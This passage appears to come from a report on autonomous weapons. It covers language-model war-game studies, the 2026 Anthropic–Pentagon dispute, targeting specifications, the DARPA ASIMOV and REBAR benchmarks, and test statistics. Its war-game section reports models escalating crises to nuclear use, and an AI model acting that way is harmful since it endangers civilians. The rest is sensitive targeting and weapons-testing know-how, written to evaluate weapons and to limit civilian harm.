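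Text games are better evidence about language models that draft plans for a human staff. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) comes closer to that use. It measures how often models choose civilian targets and dual-use targets (those that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as power stations), and it estimates civilian casualties. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and they do not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

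Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended war games with language models can expose failures but can't serve as safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He lists escalation through adjudication among the dangers, where the model that determines what happens next makes the crisis worse. Rivera and colleagues' design is open to this because GPT-3.5 described the consequences in every game, and it was also the model whose escalation rose most steeply in their neutral scenario.

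### When two automated systems face each other

Even a policy that its owner understands perfectly may behave unexpectedly against another automated system. Suppose system A answers every attack with 20 percent more force than it received, perhaps to allow for shots that miss. System B always answers with 10 percent less. B's rule looks safe, because on its own it reduces the force at every step. But after a full exchange the force has changed by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08. Starting from *F* and with multipliers *a* and *b*, the force after *n* exchanges is

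*F* × (*a* × *b*)ⁿ.

Ten shots become about 20 after nine exchanges. If each exchange takes five seconds, the doubling takes 45 seconds, which leaves a supervisor little time to notice the pattern and stop it. If A's multiplier were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the fighting would slowly die down. Each side knows only its own multiplier. A's engineers might have tested their system against a simulated enemy with a multiplier of 0.8 and seen the force fall every time.

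Real systems wouldn't follow such simple rules, but several ordinary features could raise a multiplier above one. A sensor may count decoys as missiles. Software set to require a 95 percent chance of success will often fire several missiles at each attacker. A system under attack may also lower its confidence threshold, which leads to more false engagements. The other side's software may then classify each of those as a new attack. A cap on total shots would stop the escalation but could leave the side that reaches its cap first defenseless.

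Published war games offer some support. The RAND Corporation reported in 2020 that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in a game where human players commanded partly automated forces. Rivera and colleagues found that military capacity rose steadily for every model in every scenario, although the countries could have disarmed. They also cite John Emery's history of RAND war games in the 1950s, which found that heavily computerized games were more likely to end in nuclear use. None of these games pitted two real weapon systems against each other.

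Payne's games show how much escalation can depend on which models are paired. In a scenario about a threatened alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. When it played Claude in the same scenario, the game escalated well past the first use of nuclear weapons and ended after 19 turns. The game between Claude and Gemini escalated further, to threats of all-out nuclear war, in 16 turns. Someone who tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have concluded that the scenario was fairly safe. Since each pairing played the scenario only once, chance may explain some of the difference.

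Payne also built in accidents, giving each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of coming out one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. The game told the side responsible about the accident but showed its opponent only the result. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action. In one case, it had described its plan as "strictly limited." When an autonomous weapon hits the wrong vehicle, the other side is in the same position as the opponent in these games, because it can detect the explosion but not the mistake that caused it.

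### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a public dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that take humans out of the loop entirely. It said in a statement that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. It does not reject these weapons in principle, and wrote that they may prove critical for national defense. It also said the Pentagon had not accepted its offer to work together on making the systems more reliable. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, added that without proper oversight these weapons could not be trusted to show the judgment of trained troops, as Fortune (2026) reports.

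The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes." ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Parnell gave Anthropic until the afternoon of Friday, 27 February, to agree, and said the Pentagon would otherwise end the partnership and declare the company a supply chain risk. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials also threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, called Amodei a liar who wanted to control the military personally.

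These replies dispute Anthropic's right to set limits, but none claims that the models are reliable enough to select and attack targets alone. Earlier that month, a senior official had made the more practical objection that negotiating individual uses with a supplier was not workable (The Decoder, *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models*, 2026). That concern is reasonable for an armed force that may need to act quickly, but a spokesman's statement about what the department wants today does not bind it later, whereas a contract would.

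Both sides also spoke about weapons with no human involvement, while the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those with a human supervisor. A supervised weapon controlled by a language model could therefore fall outside both Parnell's assurance and Anthropic's refusal. Anthropic's judgment covers only the most advanced general models, not the Harpy's library of radar signals or a small network that recognizes tanks. The company also did not say what error rate would be low enough.

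## Specifying permitted targets and force

People have to agree on what counts as an error before they can decide what error rate is low enough. A specification defines this by stating what a system must and must not do, precisely enough for someone else to check. A soldier can follow the order "attack enemy armor and avoid civilian harm", but it is too vague to be a specification, because two engineers could watch the same strike and disagree about whether the weapon had met it.

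### What a checkable specification contains

A specification for an autonomous weapon must list the only types of target the weapon may attack, such as three named models of tank. It must also set how much evidence the weapon needs before it treats an object as one of those types. Akay and colleagues give their hypothetical weapon a minimum overall classifier accuracy of 88 percent and a target precision of 85 percent. At that precision, 15 of every 100 objects it labels as targets would be something else. Overall accuracy does not predict who will be hit, so the specification should also set a maximum error rate for each kind of object that resembles the target.

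Engineers can mark forbidden places, such as hospitals, on a map. The weapon has to recognize forbidden objects that move, such as ambulances, and it can misidentify them. The specification must also cap the force by limiting the munition, the number of shots and any repeat strikes.

Finally, the specification must define what the weapon does when its data are inconclusive, including when a sensor returns nothing. The Patriot profile of 2003 treated a missing radio reply as a reason to attack, but a specification could have required treating it as a reason not to attack.

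All of this applies only to a stated setting. Kwik and colleagues point out that a weapon that poorly distinguishes military from civilian objects is not necessarily indiscriminate if it is designed for use underwater.

### A sample requirement

Suppose an army wants a drone with several missiles of different sizes to stop tanks in open country. One requirement might read as follows, with invented figures:

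The drone may fire at an object only if its software labels the object as a listed tank model with a score of at least 0.95, and has done so in at least 20 of the last 25 images. The object must be at least 300 meters from forbidden ground after allowing for navigation error. The drone must have seen at least 95 percent of the ground within 50 meters of the object and detected no people, buildings or unlisted vehicles there. The warhead may weigh at most 5 kg, and the drone may fire at most two shots at one object. It must not fire more than 120 minutes after launch or if any value is missing.

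"Forbidden ground" means protected sites and everything outside the search area. As a logical condition, the requirement is

fire(*x*) → type(*x*) ∈ *L* ∧ *s*(*x*) ≥ 0.95 ∧ *k*(*x*) ≥ 20 ∧ *d*(*x*) − *e* ≥ 300 ∧ *v*(*x*) ≥ 0.95 ∧ *c*(*x*) = 0 ∧ *w* ≤ 5 ∧ *n*(*x*) ≤ 1 ∧ *t* ≤ 120.

The arrow means "only if", ∧ means "and", and ∈ *L* means "is on the list". If a value is missing, the part of the condition that uses it is false.

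| Quantity | Meaning | Where the drone gets it |
|---|---|---|
| type(*x*), *s*(*x*) | Label and score of the object | Camera and recognition network |
| *k*(*x*) | Matching images among the last 25 | Recognition network and tracking software |
| *d*(*x*) | Meters to the nearest forbidden ground | Object's estimated position and a stored map |
| *e* | Possible error in that position, in meters | Navigation unit |
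| *v*(*x*) | Share of the ground within 50 meters that the drone has seen | Camera and terrain model |
| *c*(*x*) | People, buildings and unlisted vehicles found there | Recognition network |
| *w* | Warhead weight in kg | Stored before launch |
| *n*(*x*) | Shots already fired at the object | Drone's own count, which relies on tracking |
| *t* | Minutes since launch | Clock |

The drone has to sense or estimate everything here except the warhead weight and the time. Writing the condition out also reveals a gap. If a missile flies for 10 seconds, a car moving at 15 meters per second covers 150 meters before impact, so a circle with a 50-meter radius that was empty at launch may not be empty when the missile lands. To rule that out, the engineers would have to increase the radius to 200 meters. The circle would then cover sixteen times the area, and the drone would have far fewer chances to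 fire.

The requirement limits what the drone may attack but doesn't oblige it to attack anything, so a drone that never fires meets it. A buyer who wants a useful weapon needs a separate requirement for how many real tanks the drone must attack.

More seriously, the condition refers to the drone's readings, which may not match what is on the ground. If the network labels a school bus as a listed tank with a score of 0.96 in 22 images, the drone can destroy the bus and still comply with the specification. The specification also needs to limit how often the readings are wrong, for example by requiring that no more than one school bus in 10,000 pass the recognition test. Engineers can check the drone's logs to see whether it followed the firing condition, but they need trials to estimate how often a bus would pass.

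### Which legal terms translate

Treaty bans on particular weapons are among the easiest rules to translate into software, because a program can compare a munition with a list. Permitted targets are harder to list, because under Additional Protocol I an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

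A tank is a military objective by nature because it is built for fighting. A camera can detect much of what distinguishes a tank, so a list of tank models is a good way to specify tanks as permitted targets. The list is imperfect because a burned-out tank, or one whose crew is trying to surrender, may still match it.

A bridge or a truck may qualify as a target only because of its use, location or purpose. An engineer could write a rule that a drone can check, such as "at least five tanks have crossed this bridge in the past hour", but the rule would fail if those were the last tanks that needed the bridge, or if the drone arrived after they crossed. A truck full of shells can look the same as a truck full of flour. The value of a bridge's location depends on where both armies plan to go. Purpose means intended future use, so a school that the enemy plans to turn into a barracks next week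 may show no outward sign of it. Engineers can avoid these problems by leaving bridges and trucks off the target list and having a person choose individual ones, but then the weapon no longer selects those targets.

"Excessive" harm is the hardest term to translate into a requirement, because no agreed scale relates civilian deaths to military advantage. The sample requirement avoids the comparison by forbidding the drone to fire if it detects civilians or civilian objects within 50 meters. This rule is stricter than the law and much simpler to check.

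### The law's tests in one hybrid system

In 2022, Kwik and colleagues tried to keep the comparison by outlining a hypothetical targeting system that combines machine-learning software, which interprets the situation, with written rules, which apply the legal tests. The system takes in intelligence about the situation, a list of treaty restrictions and the commander's goals, expressed as minimum acceptable levels of military advantage.

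The learned part lists the possible attacks, each with a target, a weapon and a time. It predicts the possible results of each attack and their probabilities, then scores each result for military advantage and civilian harm. People would first score many sample results, and engineers would train the software to score new ones the same way. If an attack has a 70 percent chance of a civilian harm score of 0 and a 30 percent chance of a score of 4, its expected harm score is 1.2.

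The written part puts each possible attack through five tests:

1. Does it respect the treaties on weapons?
2. Does it reach the commander's minimum level of advantage?
3. If another target offers a similar advantage, does this one involve less expected harm?
4. Is the ratio of expected harm to advantage within the proportionality threshold?
5. Is that ratio the lowest of all the options?

The system rules out any attack that fails a test and ranks the rest by military advantage. Soldiers or a robot could then act on the ranking.

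Kwik and colleagues start from a human targeting process in which commanders apply these tests in sequence and repeat them until the attack begins. Their system instead applies each test to the full list of options, and a final module combines the results. This can produce odd outcomes, because an option that fails one test can still make another option fail a different test. Suppose attack A has a harm of 0.1 and an advantage of 1, attack B has a harm of 2 and an advantage of 10, and the commander requires an advantage of at least 5. A fails the commander's test. B fails the test for the lowest ratio of harm to advantage, because its ratio is 0.2 and A's is 0.1. The system therefore recommends neither attack, even if B is within the proportionality threshold. If it removed A before comparing ratios, B would pass that comparison.

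The design assumes solutions to several of the hardest problems. None of the five tests checks whether the target is a military objective, so the learned part would have to determine that when it lists the options. Kwik and colleagues concede that distinguishing combatants from civilians may still be very difficult, although they expect software to soon manage easier tasks, such as telling military from civilian aircraft. They also leave open who sets the proportionality threshold. The verdict depends on who scores the sample results, much as it did when two staff officers valued the same tank at 10 and 20.

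Kwik and colleagues argue that the law requires the tests to be transparent but is less strict about how a commander estimates harm and advantage, so a neural network could make those estimates. Separating the tests from the estimates would help investigators, who could see after a bad strike whether the threshold was too high or the harm estimate too low. But they still might not learn why the network had estimated so little harm or how it had estimated the advantage, which would leave the attack only partly explained.

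### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

Passing such tests in easy trials shows little about how a system will perform in harder ones. A drone that harms no civilians in an empty desert may still harm them in a village. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, therefore set out to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon performs in it.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), describes a 24-month program to build benchmarks, but no weapons or formal standard. DARPA planned to judge the benchmarks partly by the share of scenarios and systems they could evaluate and by how much slight changes in a scenario altered the score. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying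 to do is even possible."

DARPA's web page for the *ASIMOV* program lists aims but no results, though one of the contractors has probably published some. Kitware (2024), a software company, announced a $3.9 million ASIMOV contract with Arslan Basharat as principal investigator. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Basharat and several of Kitware's partners worked on. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding but doesn't name the program.

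REBAR starts from the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The researchers broke these down into 135 observables, which are things a simulator can record, such as whether a drone detected a particular vehicle. For each observable, a table rates features of the scene on a common difficulty scale that runs up to 100. The example table for detecting vehicles rates rain, fog, altitude and hours from solar noon.

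A scene's overall difficulty is the lowest of these ratings. In the example table, thick fog, an altitude of 6,000 meters and eight hours from noon each rate 100, but no rain rates 10, so a scene with all three and no rain rates 10. Diller and colleagues reason that a success can certify a system only up to the lowest rating. This rule prevents a drone from earning a high score just because one feature was hard. But it can mislead when a drone fails, because a failure in thick fog can look like a failure in an easy scene.

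An agent's score can also rise when it fails an observable. In a worked example, an agent passes three observables rated 30, 80 and 50, and its score is the lowest of these, 30. In a second run it fails the observable rated 30, and its score rises to 50. The failure appears only in a separate confidence figure, which falls from 100 to about 67 percent, so a buyer who looked at the score alone would prefer the second run.

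The team tried the benchmark on a simulated drone that searched for objects such as a mobile radar in 215 set-ups. The drone classified enemy and civilian objects well and usually completed its mission. However, it was poor at refraining from marking targets near bystanders, even in set-ups with low difficulty ratings. Diller and colleagues concluded that it should not be deployed where civilian bystanders are likely.

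The drone may have failed because it had no rule about bystanders. The listed conditions for engaging a target are detection confidence, observations from several viewpoints and consistent labels across images. If this list is complete, adding one line about bystanders might have changed the result. The benchmark was still useful because it exposed the omission before anyone used the drone.

### Return, delegate or disengage

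A rule about bystanders has to apply after launch, because nobody knows beforehand who will be near the target. Sari describes three ways designers can handle judgments that must be made after activation.

The weapon can return the decision to a human by sending its sensor data to an operator, who judges the target and the expected harm. This lets the decision draw on the operator's knowledge of the wider situation, but it takes time, and Sari calls it "operationally self-defeating" in his Lieber Institute article. It also needs a working communications link, which armies often lack in the places where they most want autonomy. The specification must still define what the weapon does if no answer arrives.

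Designers can instead delegate the judgment to the weapon, as Kwik and colleagues propose. The weapon then needs neither a link nor a pause, but it must assign numbers to harm and advantage and compare them. Sari notes wide agreement that current systems cannot make the value judgments that proportionality requires.

Alternatively, the weapon can disengage whenever an attack would require a judgment it cannot make. This is the least technically demanding option, but it limits the weapon's usefulness the most. As Sari points out, proportionality also covers damage to civilian property, so the weapon would have to disengage to avoid damaging even an empty farmhouse. In a town, it might hardly ever fire. An enemy who learned the rule could protect a tank by parking it beside a civilian car.

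Designers can combine these options. A drone might disengage by default but fire if an operator approves the attack within 20 seconds.

A disengagement rule is the easiest to specify because it needs only a yes-or-no condition. The sample requirement relies mainly on *c*(*x*) = 0, which doesn't require assigning a value to the tank or a civilian's life, or setting a threshold for "excessive". Testers can place a person near a target and see whether the drone holds fire. If the rule is too cautious, the drone usually just fails to attack a tank, though people can also die as a result if the tank was about to fire on the drone's own side.

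### When the system does not notice that it is unsure

A weapon can disengage only in response to something its software registers. A low recognition score will stop an attack, but an unfamiliar object such as the combine harvester can score high. Suppose a network mistakes 100 civilian vehicles for tanks, scoring 70 of them between 0.80 and 0.95 and the other 30 higher. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 would spare the 70, but the drone would still attack the other 30 because their high scores would not indicate any uncertainty.

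Peggy Wu, a research scientist at the ASIMOV contractor RTX, told The New Republic that for a machine, doubt is "really more like probability", and that the computation required grows very quickly as a system considers what else it could have done. Software can assign probabilities only to possibilities its designers gave it a way to represent.

Bystanders pose a similar problem. The condition *c*(*x*) = 0 means only that the drone detected nobody, which would also be true if trees hid everyone. The sample requirement therefore states that the drone must have seen at least 95 percent of the surrounding ground. Even then, the network may fail to recognize some people from above, such as someone lying under a blanket.

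Navigation can fail in the same way. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the estimated error *e* should grow until the drone can no longer fire. If the enemy sends false signals, the navigation unit may report a small error even when the drone is a kilometer from its calculated position. A tank beside a hospital would then appear to be safely away from forbidden ground. Engineers can add a second source, such as matching camera images to stored terrain, and treat any large disagreement between the two as a missing value. This does not help if both sources fail together, as the two Patriot batteries did when both labeled the same F/A-18 a missile.

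### Precision and contested judgments

Critics of such specifications object that a precise number can make a contestable judgment look settled. If an engineer replaces the legal term "excessive" with 0.2, later users may treat the number as a technical constant. Akay and colleagues report their scenario scores to two decimals, but changing the weighting formula reversed the ranking. Diller and colleagues call their benchmark score "objective and repeatable", yet users can adjust the tables that define difficulty. Repeating a test with the same table will give consistent scores but doesn't show that the table is right.

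Defenders of written limits can reply that a commander who decides an attack is not excessive also draws a line, but one that nobody else can inspect. Writing the line down at least lets others object to it. For example, the formula by Kwik and colleagues for choosing between two targets, as printed, selects the second whenever the two offer different advantages, however much harm that attack would cause. The law contains no such rule, and any careful reader can find and correct the error. A similar flaw in a neural network's weights could go unnoticed for years.

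The reply is persuasive only if someone with the knowledge and authority to change the specification reads it before the weapon is used. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were in writing, but the British board recognized that they were far too broad only after the Tornado's crew had died. Armed forces also have good reasons to keep thresholds secret, and this secrecy limits how many people can object.

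Developers could make review more useful by recording who chose each number, why, and which attacks would become permissible or forbidden at half or double its value. If doubling the proportionality threshold changes the verdict on most test cases, the specification depends heavily on one person's choice. If nobody can defend any particular value, a disengagement rule avoids the need for one, but it also rules out some attacks that the law would have allowed.

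## What testing can establish

The sample requirement for a tank-hunting drone needed a limit on recognition errors, such as no more than one school bus in 10,000 being identified as a tank. To show with reasonable confidence that a drone meets that limit, testers would have to present it with about 30,000 buses, and it would have to identify none of them as a tank.

### How many trials a claim needs

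Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a share *p* of the civilian vehicles it meets. If the trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a false engagement with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, and they treat any higher rate as ruled out. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives, for small *p*,

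*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If an autonomous weapon completes 100 test trials without a false engagement, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its rate of false engagements is about 3 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no false engagements, or about 4,700 trials with one.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials with no false engagement | Trials with one false engagement |
|---|---|---|
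| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 95,000 |

The last row shows roughly the rate at which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003. To rule out a rate that high before the war, testers would have needed about 60,000 flights past a battery with no aircraft shot down, which is more flights than the coalition flew in the 30 days of fighting.

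Unreliable weapons can pass short test programs. A weapon that attacks one bus in every hundred has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 trials. Even if a weapon passes 3,000 trials, the upper bound on its error rate allows for two wrong attacks in the district with 2,000 civilian vehicles.

### Independence and resemblance

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Testers who film 30 vehicles 100 times each have 3,000 trials. If the software always treats the same vehicle the same way, only 30 of those trials are independent, and the bound is about 10 percent, not 0.1 percent. When results for the same vehicle are only partly correlated, survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials per vehicle and ρ is the correlation between them. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 trials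 are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound is 1.1 percent.

It matters even more that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Suppose all 3,000 trials take place in clear weather, but a fifth of the vehicles the drone later meets are in snow. The trials put an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the error rate in clear weather, but no limit on the rate in snow. They don't rule out an error on every vehicle in snow, which would make the overall error rate about 20 percent.

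War undermines the assumptions that errors are independent and that trials match the conditions of use. Drones launched on the same morning share the same software, light and traffic, so their errors tend to occur together. The conditions of use also move away from those of the trials (distribution shift), and the enemy chooses some of them. A weakness that appears in one test scene out of 10,000 may appear every day once an enemy discovers it.

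A published claim of success is hard to use if it doesn't give the number of trials, the number of errors and the test conditions. Rafael's claim about its SPICE-250 flight tests is an example.

### Choosing among ten million combinations

Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten factors with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, trying each combination once would take more than 18 years. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists ten factors for the weather alone, from temperature to visibility. It adds terrain, bystanders, traffic and enemy actions, and puts the total number of combinations in the range of billions to trillions.

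A designed experiment reduces the number of trials by choosing combinations systematically. For ten factors with five levels each, statisticians have a standard plan of 50 trials in which every pair of levels from any two factors occurs twice. If the software fails whenever the sun is low and the road is wet, the trials will reveal it. The plan is less likely to catch failures that need three conditions, such as a low sun, a wet road and a yellow vehicle, because any three factors have 125 combinations of levels and 50 trials must miss at least 75 of them. It can also miss occasional failures. If the software fails only one time in ten when the sun is low and the road is wet, there is an 81 percent chance that it will not fail in either of the two trials with those conditions.

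The Department of Defense also recommends sequential testing, in which each round of results determines the next round of trials, and Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. A team with 500 clean live trials and 10,000 clean simulated ones might count each simulated trial as a tenth of a live one. It would then have the equivalent of 1,500 live trials, which would lower the bound from 0.6 percent to 0.2 percent. But the team chooses that weight, and if it counted each simulated trial as a hundredth of a live one, the bound would be 0.5 percent.

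Testers can search for failures instead of spreading trials evenly. Suppose a drone distinguishes buses from tanks at an altitude of 200 meters and confuses them at 1,200. The testers try 700 meters next and keep halving the remaining gap. Ten trials locate the boundary to within about a meter, if there is only one boundary and the results are consistent. Software can run similar searches over many factors at once, looking for places where a small change in the scene causes a large change in behavior.

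Random variation helps expose false cues. One of the guidebook's examples is a vehicle that stops whenever it sees a certain shade of red, whether or not there is a stop sign. A simulator that randomly repaints the scenery would probably reveal this quickly. In adversarial testing, a team or a program plays the enemy and tries decoys, false signals and misleading markings. The results depend on how well the testers guess what a real enemy would do.

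Developers can use a search program to find out what can go wrong with a weapon, but the failures it finds do not give an error rate. If the program finds 200 false engagements in 1,000 scenes, that doesn't mean the weapon has an error rate of 20 percent, because the program selects difficult scenes. If it finds none, the 3/*n* formula still doesn't apply, since the scenes are not a random sample of what the weapon will meet. Commanders need representative trials to know how often the weapon will fail.

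### Testing the simulation

Most of these methods need far more trials than a test range can provide. The Department of Defense suggests using fast simulations that could examine a system's decisions in trillions of scenarios. Its policy requires each simulation to be validated and accredited for a specific use. A simulation that accurately predicts how often a drone finds tanks on open ground may be useless for predicting whether the drone notices people under trees.

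Validating a simulation poses the same sample-size problem as live testing. If a simulation predicts one false engagement in 10,000 encounters, testers would need about 30,000 live trials without a false engagement to rule out a higher rate directly, and they use simulation to avoid running that many. They therefore compare simulated and live results on measures that every trial produces, such as recognition scores or the distance at which the drone detects a vehicle.

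The guidebook tells testers to compare the variability of simulated and live results as well as the mean, because equal averages can hide very different error rates. Suppose school buses average a score of 0.50 both in the simulation and in live flights, but the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread, is 0.10 in the simulation and 0.20 in the air. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold for a match is 0.90, the simulation predicts one false match in about 32,000 buses, while the live spread implies one in 44. Testers could detect the wider spread with a few dozen live flights.

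The recommended procedure is to run large batches of cheap simulations, then repeat the conditions testers would learn most from in more realistic and expensive tests. Conditions in which the software obviously succeeds or fails are not worth an expensive flight. If the simulations and the more realistic tests give different results, testers look for the flaw in the simulation, fix it and run the batch again. However, some autonomy software runs properly only at normal speed, which removes much of the advantage of simulating.

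### What the two American guidebooks tell testers to do

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) mainly covers machine learning. It starts from the position that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways, can be unpredictable, and can change greatly after a small change in input. Developers also change the software so often that test results from one version may not apply to the next.

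It advises testers to join a project while developers are still building the model, and to make sure an affordable test program could check each requirement. Testers should also help decide how the armed forces will use the system, since a drone meant for open desert needs a different test program from one meant for towns. Finally, it recommends supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs.

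The department's two guidebooks differ on how to test software with written rules. In February the department called it "just software" that needs only standard software testing. In September it said systems with complex written rules need special methods, and warned that large programs can be nearly impossible to analyze fully even without machine learning. The later position fits the Patriot shootdowns better, because people could read the Patriot's rules and still did not foresee what they would match.

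The September guidebook is advice, not a directive, and its editors do not claim that its methods guarantee success. It recommends testing a single component first, such as the target detector and its camera, then all the perception software together, then the whole vehicle, and finally groups of vehicles. It also recommends combining the results into an assurance case, which has much the same purpose as a safety case. The table describes several of the methods and applies them to an armed drone.

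| Method | What testers do | Use for target selection | Use for force level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model testing | Score the software on data kept out of training | Measure errors for each kind of object | Measure how often it misses bystanders |
| Hazard analysis | List harmful commands before the trials begin | Find ways it could fire at the wrong object | Find ways it could fire too many shots |
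| Failure path testing | Supply missing or invalid data | Check that it holds fire without navigation data | Check that it does not assume an empty street |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Fly the real vehicle against simulated targets | See which object it selects | See which munition it selects without releasing it |
| Cognitive instrumentation | Record what the software perceived and decided | Learn why it ignored a bus | Learn which harm estimate it used |
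| Operational testing | Have military users operate it in realistic exercises | Check selection under realistic pressure | Check whether users set sensible limits |
| Post-acceptance testing | Monitor and attack the system after delivery | Look for new kinds of error | Compare actual damage with forecasts |

Cognitive instrumentation, which records how a system reaches its decisions, matters because a weapon can pass a trial for the wrong reason. A drone may leave a bus alone because it identified the vehicle as a bus or because it failed to detect the vehicle at all. Both count as successes, but a drone that failed to detect the bus might attack it in better light. The department admits that tools for such recording are still lacking and that the records may not explain what a learned component did.

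The hazard analysis, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has a more concrete record. Analysts map the chain of control from commander to machine and ask how each command could cause harm if it were missing, wrong, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or too short a time. In a 2023 case study, a team applied STPA to a neural network that controlled an uncrewed aircraft, after the mandatory safety checks but before the test flights. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that the checks had missed, including a sometimes ambiguous handover between human and software control, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The case does not show how many hazards STPA also missed.

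### Testing the level of force

The September guidebook lists 29 methods and 15 challenges, but neither list has an entry for choosing a munition or the number of shots. Target selection has no entry of its own either, though the guidebook uses target detection as its example of a component to test first. Pentagon policy requires testers to assess lethality, but that usually means testing whether a weapon does enough damage, not whether it uses more force than it needs.

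Testers could adapt the general methods by changing one feature of a scene at a time. They might place the same tank in an empty field, then 30 meters from a house, then beside a parked bus, and record the munition, aimpoint and number of shots each time. If the drone chooses the largest warhead in all three scenes, the bystanders are not affecting its choice. Testers could also leave a burning wreck in the scene to see whether the drone keeps firing at it. STPA suits this work well because one of its categories of unsafe action, "lasting too long", covers a drone that keeps shooting at a destroyed vehicle.

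Measuring the kill probability is expensive because it requires live munitions. Suppose 32 of 50 test missiles destroy their targets. The estimated kill probability is 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.51 to 0.77. A commander who requires a 95 percent chance of destroying a target would need five missiles at the lower figure and three at the upper one. Testers would have to fire about 8,900 missiles to narrow the interval to one percentage point on either side. Even after 50 live tests, a user may therefore not know whether the software is firing two more missiles than it needs to.

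Estimates of civilian harm are even harder to test. Engineers can measure blast and fragments, but they cannot reproduce how people move around a real town. Tests with mannequins can show whether the drone counts the people its camera can see, but not how many people will be inside a particular house on the day of an attack.

### Updates and retraining

Test results apply only to the version tested. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so an improvement on snow-covered tanks may come with a new error on delivery vans. Three thousand error-free trials of the old version therefore do not put a limit on the new version's error rate. The effects of changing a written rule may be easier to isolate. If an engineer lowers the shot limit from two to one and the rest of the code is separate, testers can concentrate on the part that changed.

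The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as the Department of Defense summarizes it for testers, requires new checks after any change to a system that has passed its initial operational tests. Testers must confirm that critical safety features have not deteriorated and look for new operating states. The directive also requires them to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. The more often developers do this, the fewer trials each version gets. If a team can run 20 live trials per working day and the developers retrain the network every two weeks, each version gets 200 trials, enough for a bound of 1.5 percent.

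Regression testing recovers part of the evidence from earlier trials that a software update makes unreliable. Testers keep the scenes from those trials and run each new version on them. If they saved the camera recordings, running 3,000 scenes may take minutes, and they can examine every scene in which the new version gives a different answer. This works best for recognition and less well for a drone that steers itself, because the new version might have flown another route and never recorded those images.

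Stored scenes also become less informative with reuse. If developers see which scenes a version failed and retrain it until it passes them all, the perfect score no longer puts a bound on the error rate in new scenes. Repeated attempts can mislead even when the scenes are new. A version that attacks one bus in a hundred has a 37 percent chance of passing 100 trials, so if developers submit three equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 75 percent. A buyer who hears only about the version that passed would badly overestimate its reliability. Testers can reduce both problems by hiding some scenes from the developers, replacing them regularly and reporting every failed attempt.

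A weapon that keeps learning in use has no fixed version to test. The guidebook describes a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid everything brown. A system that meets only common situations may also gradually forget how to handle rare ones, which for a weapon could include a soldier trying to surrender.

### Software that remembers and delegates

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines software that can change its behavior without an update. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps, calls other programs, remembers earlier sessions and may assign work to other agents. Testing such systems is a practical problem because the Pentagon announced one, Agent Network, in June 2026. It is meant to scan intelligence continuously and present options to commanders, and the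 Pentagon promised to test it rigorously.

The researchers collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions underlying the practices.

| Assumption behind existing tests | How an agentic system strains it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behavior into classes and sample each one | It puts together new sequences of actions |
| Testers know the inputs when they design the test | It decides which sources to consult |
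| Its connections to other systems stay fixed | It can gain tools and agents after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent and the process is stable | Early differences affect every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes while the version number stays the same |
| The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behavior of the whole | Agents send each other messages that nobody specified |
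| A human operator can supervise it | It leaves less time to understand and intervene |

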